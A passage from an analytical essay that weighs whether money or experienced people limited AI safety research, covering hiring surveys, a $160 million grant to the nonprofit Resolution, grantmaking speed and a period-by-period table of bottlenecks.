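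In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. By then the main limit at technical organisations, even those with funding, was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors properly, so organisations were hiring mostly people who needed little supervision. That left promising juniors with nowhere to learn. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

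Few employers wanted connectors in 2024, but by late 2025 most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A student who started learning to run experiments in 2024 could finish training just as employers came to want connectors instead.

These surveys covered small samples of existing employers, and Teichman described his as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. One reader of the 2024 survey said that asking organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS also has a stake in the findings, since it trains people for the field and depends on donors who want the field to grow. But a shortage of supervisors isn't the most convenient finding for a training programme, because it means that more graduates alone won't help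 much.

The hiring process may be part of the problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a forum post from 2026, draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisations' leaders and recruitment staff. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked immediately qualified. Yet positions across the field stayed empty for months, and some employers openly said they would rather leave a position empty than risk a bad hire. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

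Most of the job-seekers had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same writers, so the sample probably includes too many frustrated people. Employers had reasons for caution, since some applicants couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs and some with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. Reading 670 applications takes 56 hours at five minutes each, a figure the post takes from another article. At the 30 seconds each that one interviewee reported, it takes under six hours, but an employer reading that quickly may miss the talent it is looking for.

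### The Resolution grant

By 2026 money had become much easier to get. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would expand its research and workshops. The largest award went to Resolution, an alignment research group founded only in June. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

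According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The base includes a small budget for Resolution's own grants to outside researchers. Resolution will spend the rest on staff, on AI models that do some of the theoretical work, and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments, and it doesn't plan any large training runs. Resolution pays well above what is normal at nonprofits and universities, but won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

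The announcement gives no hiring target or time frame. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, $108 million would pay for 36 people for three years, and the conditional money would pay for another 17. That would make one new nonprofit larger than the field was in 2015.

The condition suggests that Coefficient saw a real chance that Resolution would not find enough good people. If only money had been missing, Coefficient would have had less reason to hold back almost a third of it. However, donors often pay large grants in stages, and outsiders can't tell how much of the $52 million depends on hiring and how much on computing. If Resolution can't use that money because it lacks recruits, talent was in short supply, but if it qualifies for all of it and soon needs more, as it expects to eventually, money was still a limit.

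Resolution drew its founding researchers from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, another research nonprofit. Their move did not add anyone to the field, though they may get more done with better computing and more colleagues, and newcomers may fill the posts they left. But the British institute needs alignment experts too. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants from the institute's Alignment Project, whose entire £27 million is less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

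Coefficient Giving says the field has "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It also expects to keep rejecting many good proposals, because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets rather than because money is short. It says its impact is limited mainly by its own staff's time. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety, so $1 billion a year comes to about $14 million per person.

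Coefficient now makes decisions much faster than it did in 2016. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, it approved $10 million to help him found an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Dewey spent 100 hours on the MIRI grant, or one hour per $5,000. At that rate, reviewing the Resolution grant would have taken 32,000 hours, or 16 years of one person's work. A large grant doesn't need proportionately more review than a small one, and long delays also do harm. But fast decisions make it more likely that the false solutions Yudkowsky feared will be funded, unless the grantmakers are very good at choosing people.

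In 2012 the Singularity Institute thought that almost nobody alive was qualified for its research. Yudkowsky later said his advisers had told him the very best mathematicians wouldn't work on problems that didn't interest them, whatever the pay. The mathematicians' institute will test whether such people can be recruited. Tsimerman may have a better chance of interesting them than a stranger with money would.

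### Ideas, managers, computing, access and time

Good ideas may have been scarcer than money or people. The 2016 dispute was about whether MIRI's research direction was any good, and hiring six more people to follow it would not have settled that. An employer told MATS in 2024 that there were many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. If good ideas are the limit, more money and staff will produce more papers without much more progress. Outsiders would find this shortage hard to detect, because research on a very hard problem looks slow even when people have good ideas.

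Managers should be easier to find than mentors, because other industries train many people with management skills. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called people with management and communication skills the "low hanging fruit" of building the field. They can't fully make up for the missing mentors, though, because a project manager from a bank can't tell a junior researcher which experiment is worth running.

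For a nonprofit, a shortage of computing power is mostly a shortage of money, which donors can supply. Coefficient has been encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. Inside an AI company, a team's computing power depends on how managers allocate the chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found, and donors can't solve a shortage there.

Donors can't buy access to the companies' production systems either. Teichman found that putting safety methods into commercial models is a separate job from inventing them. An engineer has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can study this work only inside the leading companies, which mostly give it to engineers they already employ.

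How much money can relieve these shortages depends on how much time is left. With twenty years, donors could pay for doctorates and wait for some of the students to become mentors. Coefficient thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. It argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If three years are left and training takes five, donors can only compete for people who are already qualified or pay for AI agents to do some of the work.

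### Which was scarcer in each period

| Period | Best case for money | Best case for talent | Which was probably scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | The institute sometimes struggled to meet its payroll, and few grants existed for young researchers | It had no immediate plans for more money in 2011 and thought almost nobody qualified in 2012 | Money for a few individuals, talent for anything larger |
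| 2015–2016 | FLI would have rejected strong proposals without extra money | $1.186 million covered the strongest of them | Convincing research plans |
| 2017–2020 | Donors gave only tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide | MIRI got a larger grant once a reviewer liked its work | Probably talent, on thin evidence |
| 2021 to October 2022 | Donors could have paid for many more training places | A fund with money was short of good applications | Talent |
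| November 2022 to 2024 | The same fund had less than a month's grants in reserve and rejected work it liked | Growing organisations couldn't find managers | Money, especially for individuals and small groups |
| 2025–2026 | Nonprofits need far more computing power and can't match company pay | Senior researchers were scarce even where there was funding | Experienced researchers |

The conclusion for 2023 and 2024 is the best supported, because funding changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to alignment. The conclusion for 2017 to 2020 is the weakest. Organisations said they valued their staff very highly, but they would probably have said so in any year.

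The main doubt about 2025 and 2026 is how much of the shortage employers create themselves. If 20 people in each hiring round look qualified and the post stays empty, better hiring might help as much as better training. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which could let them test four or five times as many candidates. If most of those candidates turned out to need close supervision, the shortage of experienced researchers would be as severe as employers say.
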